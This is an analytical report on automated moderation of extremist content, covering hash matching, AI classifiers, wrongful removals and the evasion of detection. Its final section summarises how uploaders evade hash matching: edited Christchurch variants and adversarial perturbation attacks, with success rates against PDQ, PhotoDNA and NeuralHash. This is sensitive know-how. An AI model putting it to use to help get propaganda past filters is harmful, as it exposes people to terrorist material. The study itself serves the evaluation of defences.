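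The false-alarm rate also depends on what the acceptable items are like, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the tool. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested current AI models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled the posts by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 88% on posts that Bluesky's own system had already flagged, 84% of which were violations. On randomly chosen posts, 2.7% of which were violations, its precision was 55%.

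A lower base rate should reduce precision, but by much more than this. The published figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 68% of the acceptable posts in the first set but only about 1.5% in the second. If the rate had stayed at 68%, precision on random posts would have been below 4%. Posts that one system has already misclassified are evidently much harder to classify than ordinary ones. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate measured on random videos, such as the Home Office's, is probably too low for an archive of war footage.

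### What Facebook and YouTube reported in 2017

Bickert and Fishman announced in 2017 that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, the company had detected 99% before any user flagged it, and some before it appeared on the site. They credited mainly photo and video matching and machine learning on text, but did not say how much each contributed. YouTube, which was expanding its use of classifiers that year, reported that it had detected over 75% of the violent extremist videos it removed before any user flagged them.

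Such a share measures neither recall nor precision, because it leaves out violations that nobody found and doesn't show how many removals were wrong. It can rise as moderation gets worse. A company that removes 990 items it found itself and 10 that users reported can announce a share of 99%. If users lose patience and report only 5, the share rises to 99.5%, even though more propaganda stays up. If the company instead doubles its own removals by deleting 990 innocent posts, the share also rises to 99.5%.

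Facebook also reported that it removed 83% of later copies of terrorist content it already knew about within an hour of upload. This figure is closer to recall, but it covers copies of known items, which matching is meant to catch. It also counts only the copies that Facebook eventually noticed. YouTube later reported views as well. In 2021 it removed 836,659 videos for violent extremism, 90% to 95% of them before they had more than ten views. This is good evidence that YouTube quickly removed the videos it found.

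Measuring recall properly requires experts to label a random sample of everything on the platform, including what the classifier passed. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 posts would contain about ten violations, only enough for a rough estimate. The expense may be one reason companies preferred the number that was easier to measure.

### GIFCT's trial of combined signals

If one signal produces too many false alarms, a platform can require several at once. GIFCT tested this in March and April 2022 as a way to find posts about an attack while it was still happening, especially material from the attacker or an accomplice.

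GIFCT's staff wrote four kinds of keyword list: names of extremist organisations, phrases that suggest support for their ideology, words for mass violence, and words for immediacy such as "breaking" and "now". GIFCT called these behavioural and linguistic signals, though all four are words in a post, and "behaviour" refers to what those words suggest someone is doing. It kept the terms for Islamist extremism separate from those for white supremacism, and collected 82,440 public posts from Twitter, Instagram, Telegram, news sites, blogs and the dark web. The lists were mostly in English and Arabic, but the posts were in more than 54 languages, many of which nobody on the team could read.

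Searching with a single list of terms worked badly. For example, "AWD" can stand for Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, but far more often it means all-wheel drive. The team then kept only posts that contained an extremist term, a mass-violence term and an immediacy term, which cut the collection to 1,078 posts. The remaining posts still included a car review that described a vehicle "bombing" over rough roads.

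Of the 1,078 posts, 511 were news reports with a white-supremacist keyword, and about 18% of those were about a relevant incident or threat, usually an arrest or trial after the event. Of the posts from other websites and apps, 7% were relevant. The team found two ISIS battlefield reports that appeared shortly after attacks, but nothing from a perpetrator or accomplice in the white-supremacist incidents.

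As a rough check on misses, GIFCT compared the results with the incidents it had alerted its members to in the same period. Four of the ten Islamist attacks appeared in the data. Requiring more signals couldn't have found the other six, because posts that meet three conditions are always a subset of those that meet one. Combining signals this way raises precision but lowers recall.

The trial is weak evidence against combining signals in general. A platform can train a classifier that gives each signal a weight, so that a strong signal makes up for a missing one. It can also use private information such as account histories, which GIFCT chose not to use. The trial does show that a word reveals little about the post around it, and newer models are much better at using that context.

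### Models that read the policy

A general language model can judge whether a post breaks a written policy when given both. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models specialised for this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone may download and modify. A developer using either model supplies the policy each time it runs, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning.

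These models still need training, but on the general task of applying policies. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based the release, by rewarding the model when its verdict on an item under a given policy matched that of human experts. The company hoped this would teach the model how to get from a rule to a judgement, so that it could also apply rules it had not seen in training.

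OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to judge each item correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made it and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. A model can score this low even if it is much more accurate on each policy. With five policies, for example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent.

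The same evaluation gives both models a score of about 0.92 for "extremism". This is the share of the models' own replies, when used as chatbots, that a grader did not consider unsafe, so it does not measure how well they detect extremist posts.

Majumdar and colleagues give a better idea of how policy-reading works on a real platform, Bluesky, although its labels include threats, intolerance and graphic media but no category for extremism. Given the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations in a random sample of posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's own system, part automatic and part human, found 12% and made no false alarms. The sample had only about 27 violations, so these percentages are rough, but the difference in recall is large.

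Changing the wording of the policy had much the same effect as moving a threshold. The models flagged far too much when Majumdar and colleagues gave them only short descriptions of each label. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. Showing the models earlier decisions instead of the written rules also shifted the balance between recall and precision. For Google's open model Gemma 4, recall rose from 67% to 92%, while precision fell from 42% to 31%.

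### Extremist texts and weaker languages

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, asked four language models to pick out the extremist documents among 200,000 from Dolma, an open collection of English text for training language models. The test used three definitions of extremism: the British government's and those of two researchers, J. M. Berger and Alex Schmid.

The number of documents flagged depended on both the definition and the model. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the British definition, 205 under Schmid's and 301 under Berger's, whereas Qwen 2.5 flagged the fewest under Berger's. Llama 3.3's results were logically inconsistent. It flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 when the prompt asked for documents that met any of the three definitions. The second count should have been at least as high as the first.

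Nikolaev and Mattheis then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, recheck the flagged documents. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged and judged 10 of them extremist. Six others were hate speech without an extremist narrative, four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and most of the rest were violent or highly partisan texts or ones she couldn't place without more context. Of the ten she judged extremist, five had been flagged under the British definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's.

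With only thirty texts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The definitions were also just a paragraph long and lacked the detailed exceptions that helped so much on Bluesky. Still, the expert rejected most of these texts even though two models had agreed on every one. Fewer than one document in a thousand had passed both models under any single definition, so the low base rate surely contributed to these errors.

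Models are particularly weak at judging intention. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models to judge separately whether a text had offensive wording, harmful intent, or usable instructions for causing harm. The models often flagged mild or quoted language as offensive, and often missed hostile intent and practical instructions when asked to look for them. On a set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 25% of those with harmful intent and GPT-5.2 found 33%, though on another dataset they found 80% and 90%. The exact numbers are uncertain because the reference labels came from a formula applied to another model's scores, and newer models may do better. But most definitions of terrorist content depend on intention, and a good average score could easily hide this failure.

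Evidence on how classifiers perform in different languages comes from tests on harmful text in general. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares models that screen chatbot conversations and reports a modest gap for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has an F1 score of 87.2 for English prompts and 82.6 for Arabic ones. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low when either is low.) Averages can hide larger gaps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small trained classifier that missed 4.6% of harmful chatbot responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Much of the Hindi test material was translated from English, so the slang and coded terms that Hindi-speaking extremists use would probably be even harder to detect.

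### What a written policy changes

The main advantage of a policy-reading model over a retrained classifier is that a platform can change a rule faster. Suppose a government bans a new organisation. To update a traditional classifier, the platform has to collect the organisation's propaganda, label it along with similar acceptable material, and train and test the model. With a policy-reading model, it can add a paragraph that names the organisation, describes its symbols and exempts news reporting, and apply the new rule the same day. The platform still needs labelled examples to check whether the paragraph works, but a few hundred may be enough for a first test, whereas training would take thousands.

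Reviewers also get an explanation, which, unlike a bare score, can help them spot a rule the model has misread. But it isn't a dependable record of why the model made its decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

Training on examples is still more accurate when there are enough of them. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *ProBel* (2026) reports a similar result for propaganda in general. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5, a model trained for the task scored 0.76 in Arabic and 0.74 in English, while GPT-5, given only instructions, scored 0.65 and 0.66.

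The other difficulty is speed. In the Bluesky tests, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, or about 70,000 a day. A platform with a million posts a day would need about 14 installations running constantly, and one the size of Facebook would need many thousands. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content that needs a closer look, and sends only that to Safety Reasoner.

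In such a chain, the policy-reading model can't recover anything the first classifier dropped. If the first passes on 95% of the violations and the second recognises 90% of those it receives, together they find 85.5%. The first classifier also learned from old examples. If the newly banned organisation's videos look nothing like those examples, the platform can still miss the videos after rewriting its policy, because they never reach the model that reads it.

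## Wrong removals and misses compared

A platform can wrongly remove a video in three ways. In a technical mismatch, the software mistakes the video for something else, perhaps because its hash resembles that of a listed item. In a wrong original judgement, someone lists an item that doesn't belong on the list, and the software then correctly recognises it. In a context error, the item belongs on the list and the software recognises it correctly, but this upload is acceptable because of who posted it and why.

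A stricter threshold prevents some mismatches, but it doesn't help when the entry itself is wrong, because an exact copy has a distance of 0 and matches at any threshold. Deleting the entry solves that problem, but would be a poor response to a context error because the platform would then miss the uploads that do break its rules.

Misses have much the same causes as wrong removals. A cropped copy may fall outside the cut-off for a match. A reviewer may clear a recruitment film that should have been on the list. Somebody may also turn an ordinary photograph of a synagogue, which no list contains, into a threat by adding a caption.

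### One video posted three times

When ISIS films an execution and posts the film on its channel, a war-crimes archive may upload the same file with the date, the place and the victims' names, and a news desk may upload it with a report on the killing. The three files are identical, so they have the same hash, and matching flags all three uploads if that hash is on the list and none if it isn't.

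Assuming the platform's rules allow the archive and the news desk to show the film, only one of the three flags is for a violation, even though the matching worked perfectly. In general, when an item is matched perfectly, precision equals the share of its uploads that break the rules. If ISIS supporters post 95% of the copies, one in twenty automatic deletions is a mistake. For footage that circulates mainly among journalists and investigators, most deletions would be mistakes.

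A classifier that receives only the picture and sound also gives all three uploads the same score. Adding the title, description and channel history makes it possible to tell them apart, but can also cause mistakes. In TIME's *These Tech Companies Managed to Eradicate ISIS Content*, Dia Kayyali of the human rights group Witness gives the example of a video of a bombing's aftermath whose uploader blames ISIS in the text. The name can raise the score, just as the ISIS flag can in a newspaper photograph. War-crimes archives are especially likely to have this problem because a useful description names the group responsible. A model given a written policy should make fewer of these mistakes, though a propagandist could imitate an archive's description.

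Human reviewers can weigh context, but they also make mistakes. TIME describes a Facebook page, Eye on Alhasakah, where a Syrian citizen journalist reported on the war to 50,000 followers. Facebook's algorithms and some of its users flagged the page in late 2019. A moderator then banned it after deciding that it shared violent videos to praise them. Facebook restored the page about 12 weeks later, after TIME asked about it.

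Such mistakes still happen. In February 2026 two Instagram users posted videos of dead and badly injured people in Iran, one from a hospital in Tehran and the other from a morgue in Mashhad. Both captions warned viewers and explained what the footage showed. Meta removed the videos under its rule on graphic violence, then restored them for adults only, behind a warning screen, after the Oversight Board raised the cases. The Board is a body of outside experts that Meta funds and that can overrule the company on individual posts. Its *Graphic Videos From Iran* explains that the rule already had an exception for posts that raise awareness of abuses. The person or system that made the first decision had failed to apply it.

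### The Colombian police cartoon

The clearest documented case of a wrong original judgement is Meta's removal of a cartoon. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a mock version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed the post 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the picture to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, a hash list for material from criminal organisations, and the software then correctly matched the post to that entry.

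It also removed other users' copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. But the cartoon stayed in the bank, so any new copy would still have matched.

The entry performed even worse than the 98% suggests, because the cartoon broke no rule and so every removal was wrong, including those behind the five failed appeals. The user whose case reached the Board presumably made one of those five. On appeal, Meta dropped its original reason for removing that user's post but kept it down under a different rule, on incitement to violence. Nobody outside the company can say how many posts it removed, because Meta barred the Board from publishing the number.

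Meta had safeguards against this. Two reviewers had to agree before an item could enter a bank of this type, and the successful appeals alerted an engineering team. But the cartoon was still in the bank a month after the alert, when the Board brought up the case.

The bank was Meta's own, not the GIFCT database. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) told the Board in a public comment that it was unclear whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes in the same bank or separately. The case is therefore not evidence that GIFCT ever listed the cartoon, but any hash list could fail in this way.

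Meta replied that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an item after a small number of successful appeals. How well this works depends on how many people appeal. If the breaker trips after ten successful appeals, and 2% of affected users appeal successfully, the platform would wrongly remove about 500 copies before the pause. If the affected users are dead, in prison or offline, the breaker may never trip.

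Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* also mentions "ignore" banks, which hold acceptable items so that the software won't keep removing them. Adding the cartoon to one would have prevented its removal. A wrong entry in an ignore bank would protect a violating item wherever it appeared. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, partly because later steps in moderation can correct earlier errors. In the cartoon case, a later step corrected 210 removals one at a time while the entry that caused them stayed in place.

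For a classifier, the closest equivalent of a wrong hash entry is a wrong label in the training data. Kayyali worried that if Facebook had used Eye on Alhasakah as an example of extremism, the mistake would spread to similar pages. Facebook and YouTube told TIME that this couldn't happen, and Facebook said it regularly retrained its algorithms. One wrong label among many thousands should have little effect, whereas a wrong hash entry affects every copy of the file. But if reviewers consistently misread a certain kind of post, the classifier will learn their mistake, and retraining on new labels from the same reviewers won't remove it.

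### Syrian war footage on YouTube

The largest body of evidence on lost documentation comes from Syrian Archive, a Berlin non-profit that copies footage of human rights violations onto its own servers. Its software checks monthly whether each original post is still online. In a 2019 report for Syrian Archive, Witness and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues counted at least 206,077 videos that had become unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities.

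The losses then grew quickly. In early 2020, TIME reported that 16% of 1.7 million archived videos, or about 270,000, had been lost. That June, Asher-Schapiro and Barkawi reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the number was more than 350,000 in May. They quoted Jeff Deutch, a researcher at Syrian Archive, as saying the share had risen from 13% to 20% since January. Kayyali said in a report carried by TRT World that almost a quarter of the collection was no longer on YouTube by 2021.

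A link check shows that a video is gone, but not why. The uploader may have deleted it, or YouTube may have removed it correctly under its rules on graphic violence. When YouTube terminates a channel, it also takes down every video on it, so one decision can account for thousands of missing videos. Al Jaloud and colleagues name several terminated channels, including those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center. The 206,077 lost videos could therefore result from far fewer mistakes.

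The counts are too low in another respect, because Syrian Archive can notice a loss only if it copied the video first. YouTube said that in the second quarter of 2019 it deleted 80% of AI-flagged videos before anyone had watched them. Any Syrian footage among those would never have entered the collection.

The timing is the best evidence that automation caused many of the losses. A large part of them date from 2017, when YouTube began using algorithms to flag extremist videos, and Scripps News reported that YouTube mistakenly deleted thousands of Syrian videos in that period. The second surge came in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept YouTube's staff out of its offices and the company relied more on software. About 120,000 videos (seven percentage points of 1.7 million) were lost in five months, or 24,000 a month. Even if all 206,077 earlier losses had occurred after January 2017,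 they would average only about 7,000 a month. YouTube acknowledged in its transparency report, quoted by Arab News, that it was "removing more content that may not be violative of our policies". A few large channel terminations could explain part of the jump, but reduced human review more plausibly explains most of it.

Separating the effects of classifiers from those of matching is harder. Most of the archived videos were probably original recordings, which no hash list would contain unless somebody had already judged them extremist, and this suggests that classifiers flagged them. But YouTube and Facebook told TIME that a person always decided on flagged items that were new to the system. If YouTube kept to this before the pandemic, its classifiers flagged the Syrian footage and its reviewers wrongly confirmed the choice. Classifiers probably contributed to a large share of the losses from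 2017 on, but the counts don't support any particular percentage.

The people who lose such footage often can't contest the removal. Rudaw reports that YouTube's software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, three years after ISIS executed him for documenting the war, and that nobody could have it restored. Courts can lose evidence as well. The International Criminal Court's warrants for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied largely on social media videos for seven of the incidents.

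Platforms can remove a video from public view without destroying it. Chris Woods, who founded the monitoring group Airwars, suggested that they move such footage to a closed area for approved researchers. This would make a wrong removal much less damaging to a court case, though it wouldn't help a Syrian who needs to know where the fighting is.

### Arabic posts on Facebook

The most widely quoted error rate for Arabic is 77%. It comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020 that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributes the errors to algorithms that detect terrorist content in Arabic, but MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, attributes them to human moderators. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong.

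Whoever made the errors, the figure most likely means that 77% of the flagged posts were acceptable, a precision of 23%. It can hardly mean that Facebook flagged 77% of all acceptable Arabic posts, since that would have left very little Arabic on the site. Because violations are rare, a system can have a precision this low while wrongly flagging well under 1% of acceptable posts.

According to MPR News, Facebook found that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. WIRED applies the "nearly half" figure to advertiser accounts, reporting that this share of the disabled accounts whose owners appealed had been disabled wrongly. This figure also isn't an error rate for all removals in either version, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

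The documents are more useful for explaining why errors happened. Arabic has some 30 dialects, many of them mutually incomprehensible, and most of Facebook's Arabic reviewers worked in Casablanca. According to one document, errors on content from outside North Africa were "virtually guaranteed". According to another passage, the company barely had enough labelled material to maintain its Arabic classifier. Human reviewers didn't reliably catch the software's mistakes. Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of BBC Arabic, wrote a post criticising a conservative cleric. Algorithms flagged it for promoting terrorism, and reviewers agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff had acted wrongly on 90% of a set of his posts.

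The same weakness caused misses. Arabic speakers also saw hateful posts that Facebook should have removed, and in Afghanistan the company had no list of local slurs to build filters from. Uneven moderation across languages can also put one group at a disadvantage in a conflict. The Intercept (2022) reported that a study for Meta by the consultancy BSR found that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating content at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it was bound to miss more in Hebrew. The difference in detection rates could also partly reflect what people posted, since Meta's rules ban praise of Hamas.

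More recent figures are scarce. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and showed each to ten Arab annotators, along with a translation of Facebook's rules. For 53% of the posts, at least seven annotators found no violation. For 33%, at least seven found one, and the annotators were divided on the rest. The study's survey and annotation date from 2021.

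The 53% isn't Facebook's error rate for Arabic either. One of the researchers recruited participants through a personal Facebook account, and 93% of the responses described Facebook as highly biased. The annotators may also have read the rules differently from Facebook. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders. One was a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The annotators considered it harmless, but Facebook could treat it as praise for a terrorist. If Facebook applied its rule to the prayer as intended, the dispute is about the rule. The study is better evidence that many Arabic speakers found the deletions unjustified than that Facebook's software malfunctioned.

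For 2026, only individual cases are available, not error rates. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida that autumn. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, but continued to automate more of its moderation. None of these cases involved Arabic or extremist content, but they show that automated errors continue even though Meta's models are far better than they were in 2020.

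### When many platforms make the same mistake

Suppose 20 platforms receive the same acceptable video, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it extremist. If they judge it separately and their errors are independent, on average one platform removes it. The chance that all 20 remove it is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶, so the video almost certainly stays available somewhere.

If one company judges the video for all 20, the average is still one wrong removal, but now there is a 5% chance that all 20 remove the video, and otherwise none do.

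The average itself rises if any of the 20 can add an item to a shared list and the others delete whatever matches. One mistake then removes the item from all 20. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one platform removes the video | Chance that all 20 do | Average number of removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each platform judges separately | 64% | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 |
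| One company judges for all | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Any platform can list, and all delete matches | 64% | 64% | 12.8 |
| Two platforms must agree before listing, and all delete matches | 64% | 26% | 5.7 |

These figures are a worst case for sharing because they assume that all 20 platforms examine the video and list everything they remove, whereas GIFCT members list only what meets its taxonomy. Separate judgements are also less independent in practice. Al Jaloud and colleagues note that American companies base their policies largely on the US government's list of terrorist organisations, so they are likely to misjudge the same groups. And if 20 platforms buy the same classifier, they will make the same errors, which nobody can fix by deleting one entry as they could in a shared database.

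Sharing spreads correct judgements in the same way. Suppose the video is real propaganda and each of the 20 platforms, working alone, has a 60% chance of finding it. On average 12 will find it, and the chance that all 20 will is about 1 in 27,000. But at least one almost certainly will, and with a shared list the others can then match any copy that hasn't been altered too much. A platform that gives up sharing to avoid correlated wrong removals also loses this large reduction in misses.

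### Whether members really decide for themselves

Al Jaloud and colleagues argue that a single database used across the internet multiplies errors. GIFCT replies that its members decide independently what to do about a match. Independent review, if it happens, greatly reduces wrong removals. Suppose one wrong entry matches a video on 20 platforms, and reviewers recognise the mistake 90% of the time. If all 20 platforms review their matches, an average of two remove the video. If only five review them and the other 15 delete automatically, an average of 15.5 remove it.

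The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that small platforms have less capacity to examine the material behind shared signals. After an attack, a file-hosting service might get 5,000 matches in a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day, and a minute is short for a video in a language the reviewer may not understand. A service with one moderator would have to delete matches unseen, leave some of them up, or hide them until someone has reviewed them. Hiding them makes mistakes easier to reverse but also delays news reports when people most need them.

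Large companies skip review too, as Facebook did with its automatic blocks after Christchurch. When a reviewer does look, their judgement isn't fully independent, because a label such as "ISIS, recruitment" already suggests the answer. So GIFCT is right about who has the authority to decide, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone at the receiving platform looks at the video.

Even so, it is no safer for a small platform to do without the database. A participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that not using shared hashes probably carried larger human rights risks than using them. A service with one moderator and no hash list would miss most of the propaganda it hosts, and a classifier would give that moderator another queue of flags to check.

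### How each method fails, and at whose expense

| Failure | Matching | Learned classifier | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical mismatch | An unrelated image has a similar hash | An acceptable post resembles violating training examples | The uploader, most often in a language or dialect with little training data |
| Wrong original judgement | One bad entry affects every copy, on every platform that deletes matches unseen | Repeated labelling mistakes raise the scores of similar posts | Everyone who posts the item, or whole groups whose posts reviewers misread |
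| Context error | The software flags every copy of a listed item, whoever posts it | The model lacks the surrounding text, or takes a group's name as a sign of support | Journalists, archives, victims' families and courts |
| Missed copy | Cropping, borders or mirroring push the hash past the cut-off | The model may still recognise the content, but can score it too low | People shown in the video, and viewers |
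| Missed new item | The software can't find it until somebody lists it | The model finds it only if it resembles the training examples | People whom the group recruits or attacks |
| Missed threat in a caption | The picture is harmless and on no list | The model finds it only if it reads the caption | The people under threat |

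## How each method is evaded

Most of the misses described so far are accidents, but some people cause them on purpose. They can alter a known item until its hash no longer matches. They can produce new material, which no hash list contains and which a classifier recognises only if it resembles the training examples. They can use software to compute a small change that moves an image across a detector's threshold, which works against both perceptual hashes and classifiers. They can also corrupt a hash list or a training set, so that the system misses violations or removes acceptable posts.

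### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast about 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. The video was new, so only a classifier or a user's report could have alerted the company during the broadcast, and neither did. Facebook's classifier for graphic violence gave the stream a fairly low score, according to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, which draws on an internal Facebook document from June 2019.

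*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), by Facebook vice president Rosen, explains that the company needed many thousands of examples to train a classifier, and footage like the Christchurch gunman's was rare. A system that flagged such footage too readily could also flood reviewers with livestreamed video games, which look similar. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) reports that another executive told British lawmakers the gunman's head-mounted camera had made the video harder to recognise. The gunman probably chose that angle for its effect on viewers, but it worked as well against the classifier as a deliberate attempt to evade it.

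User reports also failed. The first came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and Facebook did not prioritize it because it fast-tracked reports about recently ended streams only when they were for suicide. The original video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it, shortly after the New Zealand police contacted the company.

To get training data, Facebook then sought camera footage from police firearms training in the United States and Britain, according to its *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019). Gizmodo reports that the new data, which also included military videos and footage of recreational shooting, cut the time the system needed to flag a livestreamed shooting from five minutes to about 12 seconds. That figure doesn't measure false alarms from video games, which Rosen had named as a main difficulty.

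The retraining closed one gap but left others. Gizmodo lists later broadcasts that Facebook's systems missed, including the shooting of a retired police captain in 2020 and a bomb threat in 2021 that stayed live for hours. The Next Web (2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Facebook's AI still couldn't consistently identify first-person shooting videos, though some of the evidence may predate the retraining.

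### The copies

Once Facebook knew about the video, it had to find copies of it. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reports that the company hashed the original so that its software would automatically remove similar copies. Of the 1.5 million copies that Facebook removed in the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million, or about 80%, at upload. The share of all copies blocked at upload must be lower, because the 1.5 million excludes an unknown number that Facebook never found.

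Rosen attributes the roughly 300,000 copies that got through to the number of different versions. A core group kept uploading copies edited to defeat detection. Many more people unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television, recording their screens or cutting the video into new formats. Facebook traced some versions to a copy that a user had linked to on 8chan because they showed the same browser toolbar. The company found more than 800 visually distinct variants, and compared soundtracks for some that its image matching could not recognise.

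On average, each variant accounted for nearly 1,900 of the 1.5 million copies. This ratio explains why matching stopped so many of them despite the edits, since the software can block all later copies of a variant once a platform has discovered it.

Three days after the Christchurch attack, GIFCT announced in *Industry Cooperation* (2019) that its members had shared hashes of the 800 variants, along with web addresses, through the common database. Thirteen companies had access to it at the time, according to GIFCT's *Transparency Report*. A small service such as JustPaste.it could therefore look for versions that Facebook had spent days finding. In *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content*, Wright (2019) counted over 1,000 Christchurch hashes that September, and by the end of 2025 the Christchurch label covered more than 90,000.

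The number of copies that hash sharing stopped is unknown. Tech Against Terrorism (2019) recorded that YouTube removed tens of thousands of videos, but the figure doesn't separate videos caught with another company's hash from those YouTube found itself.

Facebook's own count had reached 4.5 million items by 30 September, 97% of which it found before anyone reported them. A spokesman told the NZ Herald that media matching had identified most of them at upload. The total includes more than blocked attempts at evasion, since Facebook also removed news organisations' still images, which its rules would normally allow, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019).

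The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight copies still on Facebook a year after the attack. One was sped up, another was in black and white, and some appeared to be recordings of another device's screen. Two of the eight carried a warning about graphic content, so Facebook had apparently noticed the violence without recognising the video as one it had banned.

On 9 October 2019, a gunman killed two people in Halle, Germany, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's gaming platform. GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol, an emergency procedure for alerting members and sharing hashes, for the first time. At about 9:15 a.m. Pacific time, GIFCT learned that copies were circulating. It declared the incident 54 minutes later and closed it the next morning (GIFCT, 2019). Members shared hashes of 36 visually distinct videos, far fewer than after Christchurch.

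Fewer people may have tried to spread the Halle video, so the new procedure may not deserve the credit. Figures on upload attempts at each company would help settle this, but the Otago Daily Times' *Social networks withhold data on shooting video* reports that the companies did not release them.

### Changes computed against a hash

Cropping a picture or filming a screen visibly changes the image. Software can instead search for a change that moves the hash past the matching cut-off but leaves the picture looking much the same. How well this works depends mainly on the attacker's access to the hash function. An attacker who knows how the function works can calculate which changes affect the hash most. If the attacker can only submit images and see the resulting hashes, the number of tries matters.

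Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, concluded that evasion was easy. They assumed an attacker with limited access but no practical limit on the number of tries. Their attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of images across five hash functions. It succeeded on every image they tried against PDQ, even at cut-offs of 70 to 90 bits, which are much looser than the 31 bits Meta recommends.

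Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). They tested PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which Apple developed to find child sexual abuse material on its customers' devices. They allowed about 5,000 tries per image and required the picture to stay recognisable, with a typical change per pixel of less than a tenth of the brightness range. An attack counted as a success if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. The table gives the best result of any attack on 100 photographs, with two easier targets for comparison.

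| Share of hash bits the attack had to change | PDQ | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 10% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| At least 30% | 1% | 28% | 92% |

Madden and colleagues describe all three hash functions as notably robust. At their 30% target, that description fits PDQ well and NeuralHash fairly well, but PhotoDNA failed on 92 of the 100 images.

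The number of tries explains most of the disagreement over PDQ. At the 90-bit cut-off (35% of the hash), Jain and colleagues kept the change within the same one-tenth limit for 73% of images. Madden and colleagues did so for 1% of images, at a slightly easier target. But Jain's attack could use up to 8 million tries per image, 1,600 times as many as Madden's.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited tries against PDQ, because Meta has published the code and anyone can compute PDQ hashes on their own computer without a platform noticing. A limit of 5,000 tries makes more sense for PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses under non-disclosure agreements, but PhotoDNA was the easiest of the three to evade within that limit.

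The 30% target is also too demanding as a measure of evasion. Madden and colleagues chose it because most pairs of unrelated photographs differ by more than that. An uploader only needs to get an altered image past the platform's cut-off, which at Meta's recommended setting means changing 32 bits, or 12.5% of the hash. The success rate against PDQ at that setting would be between 10% and 64%, even with only 5,000 tries.

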